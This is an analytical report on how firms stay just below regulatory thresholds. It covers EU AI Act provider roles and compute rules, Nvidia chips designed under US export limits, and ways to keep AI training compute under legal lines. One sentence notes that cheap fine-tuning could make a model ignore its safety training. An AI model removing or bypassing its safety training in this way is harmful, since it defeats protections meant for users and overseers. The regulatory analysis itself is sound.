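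Glovo announced on December 2, 2024 that it would employ its Spanish couriers, one day before its co-founder Oscar Pierre was due in a Barcelona court as part of a criminal investigation. Its German parent, Delivery Hero, expected the change to reduce its 2025 earnings by about €100 million, which is a rough measure of B, the burden saved. The two fines together came to €136 million, about 16 months of savings, and Glovo had resisted employing its couriers for more than three years. The fines alone therefore probably did not make employment cheaper. Claims for unpaid social security contributions and the prospect of a criminal trial raised the expected penalty much further.

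### Who counts as the provider of an AI system

One firm may train an AI model, another build a product on it, and a third use that product on its customers or staff. The AI Act assigns duties to such firms by role. For a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of data, write technical documentation, design for human oversight and complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The deployer's main duties are to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep records.

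These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Any steps firms take now to avoid becoming providers of high-risk systems are advance planning.

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other business becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate with the new provider, but it does not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

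Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chatbot a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose, even though it has not changed the underlying model. Schnurr finds it much less clear whether a company becomes a provider when it gives all its staff the same chatbot and people in HR use it to summarize CVs or compare candidates. Counting that as a new purpose would make many ordinary users providers.

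The original provider also has some influence over when a customer becomes the provider. A modification is substantial only if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A broad assessment therefore keeps later changes within the original provider's responsibility, while a narrow one makes it easier for a customer to become the provider by accident. Schnurr's retailer, which buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs, probably becomes the provider if it starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video interviews. If it only changes the scoring weights in the vendor's own settings, its status is uncertain, although the change could alter who gets a job.

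Sometimes no firm takes on new duties. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a risk score from one vendor to set the alarm thresholds of another vendor's patient monitor. The first vendor updates its score as its approved plan allows, and the monitor becomes less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Patients face a new risk, but neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification.

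A joint-employer finding adds a second responsible firm, while Article 25 mostly replaces one provider with another. This ensures that the system has a provider, but that provider may be the firm that understands the system least.

### The one-third rule for modified models

The AI Act has separate duties for *general-purpose AI models*, such as large language models, but Article 25 does not explain when a firm that modifies one becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the firm becomes a provider if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

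If a base model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third line is 10^25 FLOP. A firm that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP for further training (17%) stays below it, and one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 (40%) is over it. Because the base model is also above the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, the second firm's version inherits that status, and the firm has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The original developer remains responsible for the base model.

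A modifier may not know how much compute went into the base model, since developers often keep the figure private. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the smaller modification exceeds.

| Compute used for the modification | Share of the base model's compute | Base compute known (line at 10^25) | Base compute unknown (line at 3.3 × 10^24) |
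|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 17% | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Provider | Provider |

The Commission set the line as a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. The same extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed line would have caught routine changes to large models and missed drastic changes to small ones. To reach the line by ordinary training, a firm would need about a third as much data as the original developer used. For a model trained on 15 trillion words, that is another 5 trillion, and a bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents would not come close. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider, and the Commission expects few to qualify for now.

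The guidelines close some routes around the rule. A contractor that modifies a model on behalf of the original developer does not count as a separate modifier, so a lab cannot shed its duties by outsourcing the last stage of training. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids use of its model in the EU and another firm builds it into a European product anyway, that firm becomes the model's provider. As with Article 25, someone always holds the provider role, though an integrator that never saw the training data will struggle to write the required summary of it.

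Firms seem to have other ways to avoid the duty. The rule compares one modifier's compute with the original model's, so on its wording two unrelated firms could each add 6 × 10^24 FLOP, one after the other, and both stay under a third, although together they would have added as much as the 40% modifier in the table. Control of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is also an important factor in deciding who modified it. A customer that fine-tunes a model through a lab's online interface, while the lab keeps the weights, could argue that the lab did the modifying. Either argument could fail, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

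### What firms have done and what they might do

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build AI agents. The company obtained a legal opinion and regards itself in most deployments as a *distributor*, which has lighter duties than a provider. Its reasons are that it leaves the underlying language model unaltered, adding only prompts and access to documents and databases, that it does not train on client data, and that it excludes high-risk uses. An unnamed IT company that sells chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 under its own brand also limits itself to prompts and document retrieval, and blocks high-risk uses through its usage policy and technical limits.

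The two companies use similar methods, but Endal and colleagues call the IT company a downstream provider and Unique AI a distributor. In their account, no regulator has tested either label. One author's firm advised the IT company, so the account is partly an adviser's report on its own client. It also doesn't show avoidance in any strong sense, because prompts and document retrieval are the cheapest way to build such products, and both companies might have built them the same way without the AI Act.

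Yew and colleagues predict more deliberate behavior. They suggest that providers will describe a system's intended uses narrowly, which reduces the testing they have to do and makes a customer with another use in mind more likely to become the provider. They also expect deployers to steer a high-risk system with written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that they can deny having made a substantial modification even when the effect is the same. They present these as hypotheses and acknowledge that little avoision of the AI Act had been documented at the time. The closest precedent in their paper comes from European data protection law, under which Microsoft argued that a school, as the "controller" of its students' data, had to tell students how their data was used.

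Later guidance has changed the incentives behind both predictions. Under the one-third rule, published a month after the paper, firms have little need to prompt instead of fine-tune to avoid becoming a model's provider, because almost all fine-tuning falls below the threshold. The tactic still has a purpose for high-risk systems, but it may not work, because the legal definition doesn't depend on the technique. Schnurr's list of changes that could affect compliance also includes revised prompts that unlock new capabilities. Mayer Brown reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. This gives providers a reason to write the narrow descriptions that Yew and colleagues expected.

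The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Proposals for a better modification test

The main objection to the one-third rule is that compute is a poor proxy for a modification's effects. Endal and colleagues point out that a modification can use little compute and still substantially change a model's risks. For instance, a firm could fine-tune a model on a small set of examples that teach it to ignore its safety training.

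Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether a modification introduces new risks or worsens existing ones. They also suggest keeping a copy of the unmodified model. If it passes a test that the modified version fails, the modifier is probably at fault. This would make it harder for the developer and the modifier to blame each other, but the developer would have to keep old versions running and give testers access to them.

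For high-risk systems, Schnurr recommends published lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in predictable rules, but European regulators already provide such lists for medical device software. Lists are easy to apply but also easy to design around. Consequence scanning is harder to design around in principle, but the firm modifying the system would presumably carry out its own scan, and if it wants to remain a deployer, it has a reason to find nothing.

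Hacker and Holweg would also make whoever becomes the new provider under the AI Act the manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A firm that became the provider by modifying a product would then have to pay for harm caused by defects as well as write documentation. But if the two roles matched exactly, a firm that kept its modification just small enough to avoid becoming the provider would also escape the manufacturer's liability. A badly placed threshold would therefore hurt people seeking compensation as well as regulators.

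## AI chips built to sit just under export limits

Europe's one-third rule is too recent to have produced much visible avoidance. The United States has limited sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and since then Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, has built at least five products to fit under the limits. The limits and the chips' specifications are public, so anyone can check how close each chip comes.

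### Cutting the transfer rate

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to get a license before sending the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau, known as BIS, is the U.S. Commerce Department's export control agency, and it presumed that it would refuse most applications. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both of these limits:

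- a processing figure of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips, not counting memory

Nvidia's A100 had a transfer rate of exactly 600 GB/s. It performed 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives a processing figure of 4,992. BIS seems to have set both limits with this chip in mind.

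A chip below either limit was outside the category, so Nvidia could choose which limit to stay under. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power but a transfer rate of 400 GB/s, according to Guru3D. In 2023 it also reduced the transfer rate of the H100, a newer chip with about three times the A100's processing power, and sold this version in China as the H800.

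The transfer rate matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. Slower links leave chips idle, but engineers can reduce the idle time by reorganizing the work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using custom software to use the links more efficiently.

In 2023 BIS conceded that chips below its export limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. A new limit doesn't affect chips that have already been delivered. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, more than a year after the government stopped sales of the H800.

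### The October 2023 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the transfer rate with a test of performance density. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a response to workarounds. The bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new text has no such limit.

BIS kept the processing figure but gave it a clearer formula and called it *total processing performance* (TPP). It added density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, because a buyer could otherwise have matched one banned chip by combining several smaller ones. For chips meant for data centers, the two figures worked together as follows.

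| TPP | License needed for China | Advance notice to BIS can replace the license |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | At any density | Never |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| Under 1,600 | Never | No notice needed |

The middle tier covered less powerful chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large AI systems. An exporter had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether the government objected.

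BIS announced the rule on October 17, 2023, and planned to apply it from November 17. It had warned that long delays let Chinese buyers stockpile. Even a month gave Nvidia a reason to ship early, and Fortune (2023) cited a report that the company was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the limits applied immediately to its data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). That ended sales of the A800 and H800, about a year after the first rule.

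### How closely the H20 fits

Weeks later, on November 9, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three replacement chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. It described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line".

The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2,368 either way (296 × 8 or 148 × 16). That is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. Its density is 2.9 against a limit of 3.2, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Nvidia therefore didn't have to get a license or give notice.

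The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimeters. The H100's density is 19.4. The formula counts silicon even if the manufacturer has switched part of it off, so Nvidia could lower the density by reducing the chip's processing power. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives the reduction in cores as 41%, but the H20's rated processing power is about 85% below the H100's, so Nvidia must also have limited the remaining cores.

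Each of the three new chips falls just below a different limit. According to specifications published by Tom's Hardware, the L20 has a TPP of 239 × 8 = 1,912 and a silicon area of about 609 square millimeters, which gives a density of 3.1. The L2 has a TPP of 193 × 8 = 1,544, and chips under 1,600 face no density test.

| Chip | On sale in China | Figure that the rule tested | Chip's value | Government's next move |
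|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 | Transfer rate of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | Covered by the October 2023 rule |
| H800 | 2023 | Transfer rate of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | Covered by the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | Early 2024 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | License requirement in April 2025 |
| L20 | 2024 | Density of 3.2 | 3.1 | Not named in the April 2025 requirement |
| L2 | 2024 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 | Not named in the April 2025 requirement |

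Nvidia also gave the H20 a transfer rate of 900 GB/s, more than twice the A800's. It had reduced the rate when BIS used it as a criterion for export limits, and raised it again after BIS dropped that criterion.

### What the H20 was still good for

The 2023 limits measured arithmetic speed, which is usually the bottleneck in training a model. Neither rule measured memory speed, which often matters more when running a finished model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word).

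A model with 13 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 26 gigabytes. The H20 reads memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, so it takes 6.5 milliseconds to read the whole model once. The H100 reads at 3.35 terabytes per second and takes about 7.8 milliseconds. If memory is the only constraint, the H20 is 19% faster, even though it is the weaker chip.

Published estimates are close to that. Patel and colleagues put the advantage at over 20%. *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips*, from Architects' Tech Alliance, measured 10%, but only for one chip running one 13-billion-parameter model. The advantage disappears when an operator handles many users' requests in large batches, because arithmetic speed then limits performance again.

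The H20 would have been a poor substitute for the H100 for a Chinese company training a frontier model, but a company serving a chatbot lost much less by using it. The H20 cost around $12,000 a chip, according to Wccftech.

### The license requirement and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, transfer rate or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits had not covered these features.

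This was in effect a designation, since the H20 fell below every number in the published rule. It came about 18 months after the 2023 rule and a little over a year after Nvidia began taking orders. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The expected penalty (E) for misclassifying the chip had been close to zero, because Nvidia's figures were public and accurate. Nvidia's main risk was that the rule would change after it had committed to production.

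In August 2025 the government changed direction and agreed to license H20 sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue, although Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 with a 25% surcharge, according to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025).

TechInsights put the H200 at 13 times the H20's computing performance, which overstates the gap. The H200 figure of 3,958 trillion operations per second appears to be calculated with the chip skipping multiplications by zero, while the H20 figure isn't. The export rules count operations without that shortcut, which roughly halves the H200 figure and gives the chip a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, still 6.7 times the H20's.

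The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into the regulations in January. BIS now considers applications for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well within both limits, while AMD's MI325X, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, only just qualifies. BIS described the rule as covering "commercially available" chips, and this time it seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. The rule also made memory speed a published limit for the first time.

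The January rule kept the license requirement. Exporters have to show, among other things, that sales to China won't delay American orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the change was needed to protect American leadership in AI, which was also the government's original reason for restricting chips.

### Whether the H20 defeated the limit

Nvidia's defenders can point to BIS's own explanation of its rules. In 2023 BIS said it had chosen focused controls to restrict trade where security required it "while not impairing trade for civil applications". Any such limit leaves some chips legal just below it. BIS had even created a tier for weaker chips that required only notice, and the H20 fell below that too. On this view, Nvidia read a published limit and built a chip that complied, much as Saab asked regulators which seating layout would make its vehicle a light truck.

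There was also a commercial argument for letting firms sell chips just below the limits. Commenters on the 2022 rule told BIS that American firms reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, and that the controls were helping Chinese suppliers. Patel and colleagues, who ranked Huawei's Ascend 910B between Nvidia's A100 and H100 in performance, reported in 2023 that large Chinese cloud companies were already buying it. If Nvidia had sold nothing in China, Huawei would have faced little competition there.

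This defense is weak for the A800 and H800. BIS wanted to keep China from training advanced AI with American chips, and both chips allowed such training at close to full speed. BIS called its 2023 changes a way to "prevent technical workarounds", which suggests it had not meant to permit those chips.

The case for the H20 is stronger. The 2023 limits targeted training, and losing 85% of the processing power is a real handicap there. Unlike Ford's temporary rear seats, the change did reduce the harm that the limit was meant to prevent. But the 2022 rule also listed harms that come from running AI systems, including military planning and the surveillance of citizens, and for those uses the H20 was about as useful as the chip it replaced. Running models also became more important after 2023, as newer ones began to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. The limit was reasonable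 when BIS wrote it, but it had become less restrictive in practice by 2025, even though Nvidia hadn't changed the chip.

### Renting the chips abroad

Export rules apply when somebody ships a chip, so a Chinese company could use an H100 by renting computing time in a Malaysian data center, without Nvidia having to design a weaker version.

In 2023, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. Its rule that year required licenses for sales to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they were located. BIS only asked for comments on renting chips in foreign data centers, and that gap stayed open for another three years.

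A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to bring remote access to controlled chips into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or passes on controlled chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or that have a parent company there.

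"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. A data center could give Chinese customers access to 757 H200s and stay below that. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s totaled about 32 million TPP, so renting a similar cluster abroad would now require a license.

The rule also covers some redesigns. It counts data centers together if they are networked to work as a unified whole, and it applies to an operator that starts with other customers and then switches to Chinese ones. Operators that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also extends the license requirement for the chips themselves to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It formally repeals most of a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures,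 according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator might go further and run several unconnected sites, each just under 12 million TPP. A Chinese company might also rent from several unrelated operators, since the limit, as Morrison Foerster describes it, applies to data centers and not to the customer's total. Either arrangement would make it hard to train one large model, because chips at separate sites would have to work together. It would hinder running a finished model much less, because an operator can send users' requests to different sites. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how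 the rule adds data centers together.

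## Keeping an AI model below a compute threshold

American export rules limit how fast an exported chip can do arithmetic. Several AI laws instead count the arithmetic used to train a model, and impose duties once the total passes a threshold. The total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can train a weaker model, or try to get the same abilities from computation that the law doesn't count.

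### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has these capabilities. Providers of systemic-risk models have extra duties on testing, incidents and security. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

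California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained a model above it, or started to, is a *frontier developer* and must publish a report on each new frontier model they release, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies are covered.

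New York's RAISE Act adopted both of California's numbers in a March 2026 amendment. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Law | Line | What counts towards it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Computation that adds to the model's abilities before deployment, including later training and making private training data | In force |
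| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | The original run and later modifications | Starts January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a cost above $100 million | The original run, with a separate line of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Unclear for fine-tuning | Revoked in January 2025 |

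The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023. The AI Act lets the Commission change it without new legislation and requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

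The Commission does not appear to have changed the number since. Uuk (2026) summarized the November 18 meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* and mentioned no revision.

### Why lawmakers count compute

Training compute has practical advantages for a regulator. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that developers can't train a model without it, can estimate it before they start, and can have the figure verified afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a compute threshold leaves out universities and small companies without a separate exemption. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's 2024 estimate that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost $7–10 million to train and a 10^26 FLOP model $70–100 million.

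The main reason, though, is that compute predicts ability. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, regular patterns in which a model makes fewer prediction errors as its size, training data and compute grow. The relationship is less regular for specific skills. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Nobody knows in advance where such jumps will occur, so lawmakers can't set a threshold just below each one.

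The proxy also weakens over time. The same article includes an estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that pace had held from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, there would have been four doublings, a factor of 16, and a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 6 × 10^23. The compute used to train leading models was also growing four- to fivefold a year, so a model that only just passes 10^25 FLOP today is probably far from the frontier.

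The Commission has reasons both to raise its compute threshold and to lower it. According to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in 2025 that many models were probably over the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier abilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would exclude models that no longer stand out, and lowering it would cover efficient models like DeepSeek's. Regnier also wanted to supplement the threshold with capability tests.

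### Adding up the stages of training

Developers first pretrain a large language model on an enormous body of text, which gives the model its general abilities. They then fine-tune it on smaller, selected datasets and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. The Commission's rule of thumb estimates compute as six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for later training. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% over the European threshold. If only the largest run counted, the model would be 20% under it.

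The AI Act counts cumulative compute, so this model exceeds the threshold. The developer can't reset the count by calling the later version a new product, because the European Commission treats anything the same provider does to a model after its main pretraining run as development of the same model. SB 53 also adds together the compute used in each stage, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

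A developer near the line could still influence its estimated total through its assumptions. The Commission lets providers estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for about 64 days, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer assumed 50% of peak speed, but 9.9 × 10^24, just under the line, if it assumed 45%.

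The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. A developer that knows the true figure and reports a lower one is evading the law, but an outsider would struggle to prove it. The Commission expects providers to write down their assumptions, which investigators can then check. In November 2026 three nonprofit organizations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify claims about compute, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk).

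Splitting the stages between two unrelated companies may work better because of the one-third allowance for modifying another firm's model. If the second company added 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the 8 × 10^24 model, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, but neither company would clearly be the provider of a model with systemic risk.

Fine-tuning improves general ability less than its share of compute suggests. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute improves a model's pretraining performance by about 2%. They proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original compute. Fine-tuning in the example uses 37.5%, so it would count.

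Their exemption would create a small loophole. A developer could pretrain at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, add 14% in fine-tuning, and stay under a US threshold of 10^26 despite using 1.08 × 10^26 in total. The 2% figure also does not reflect large gains on particular tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models with their base versions, including Google's Minerva, which was built for mathematics. In all three, fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute and could still raise test scores considerably. Counting every stage, as the EU and California now do, is simpler and leaves less room for dispute.

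### Training a small model from a large one

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", often on text the teacher generated. Harned describes how a company could use this to get around the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company would train a teacher above the threshold, never offer it in the EU, and release only a student that is nearly as capable.

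Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model with 400 billion parameters and keeps it in-house. The teacher generates 3 trillion tokens of training text, which the developer also keeps private. Generating a token takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train on one, so this uses 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student model has 20 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the teacher's. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the compute would add up as follows.

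| Computation | FLOP | Counts towards the student's total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing private training text | 2.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| **Counted total** | **4.2 × 10^24** | |

The student comes in at less than half the line, although the whole project used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The result depends on how much generated text the developer discards, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce that text too. If the teacher model wrote 30 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth, generating the tokens would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough on its own to put the student model over the threshold. The developer could avoid this by publishing the text, because the Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Few companies would want to, since rivals could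 then train on it too.

Another passage in the guidelines could still put the student model over the threshold. The Commission wrote that distillation makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, and that it therefore understands "model" broadly. If the student is only a later stage of the teacher, the relevant compute total is the teacher's. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) takes roughly this view and concludes that smaller variants carry the compute of the original. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of a parent model's training. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

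Under Article 51, compute only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and a model below the threshold still has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Harned thinks this could defeat the strategy. The capability test would apply to a student model that rivals the best models on sale, but probably not to one that trails them by a year, since the Commission judges high-impact capabilities against the current leaders.

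Lighter duties are arguably fair for a student model that really is weaker than its teacher. The teacher may pose the greater danger, and its developer can keep using it inside the company. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties. Using the teacher to produce training data for a commercial student might qualify, though the Commission doesn't give this example.

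Under SB 53 the same plan would achieve less. A company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, whether or not it releases the teacher. By releasing only a small student, it might avoid the report on a new frontier model, but a company with enough revenue would still need a plan for catastrophic risks.

### Expanding a model and computing more at the time of use

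*Model expansion* means training a small model, adding parameters to it, and continuing to train it. The larger model starts with what the smaller one has learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch.

The Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer reuses, so a company can't leave the first stage out of its total. But it doesn't count the compute saved by reusing them. If the small model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the expanded one took another 6 × 10^24, the total is 8 × 10^24. If the estimates are right, a developer starting from scratch would have needed between 1.0 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 for the same result.

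The largest estimated reductions in training compute come from using more *inference*, the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. A model can write out many attempts at a problem and choose among them, or reason at length before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually makes up for about 100 times less training. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training.

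A model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP might match one trained with 2 × 10^25 if it uses much more compute to answer each question (inference). If an ordinary answer costs one cent, each of these answers would cost between $1 and $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot but affordable for someone who needs a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in one company's software. Neither the EU nor the American laws count inference, and the abilities it adds may only appear after release, when a customer decides to spend more.

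Users can also combine several models. Harned describes a *mixture of agents*, in which models work from each other's answers. Researchers combined six openly available models this way and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that predicts which answers people will prefer. Each model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Predicted preferences are weak evidence about dangerous abilities. Still, the result shows a difficulty for the laws, because they set compute thresholds for single models and no single developer trained the combination.

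### Converting the savings back into compute

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the compute count for each technique, so that a model's total reflects how much compute ordinary training would have needed to produce the same abilities.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed fix | Position under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance at 14.4% of the original compute | Count it above 15% (for the US order) | All of it counts |
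| Distillation and other reuse of models | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Allow for a saving of up to 10 times | The student's training and private data count, but not the teacher's training |
| Expansion | 20–76% less training compute | Add back the saving | Both stages count, but not the saving |
| More inference | About 100 times less training for 100–1,000 times more inference | Take inference into account | Not counted |

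The estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. They also date from early 2025, and developers have since changed how they use reinforcement learning and inference, so the rough size of each effect is more useful than the exact number.

The adjustment for distillation would catch the student model in the example by multiplying its 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training by ten, to 1.8 × 10^25. But a student model that a university trained with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP on the answers of an ordinary public model would also exceed the threshold. The compute that distillation saves depends on how good the teacher model is, and a single multiplier can't reflect that. Adjusting for inference is harder still, because the provider would have to predict how much compute its customers will use.

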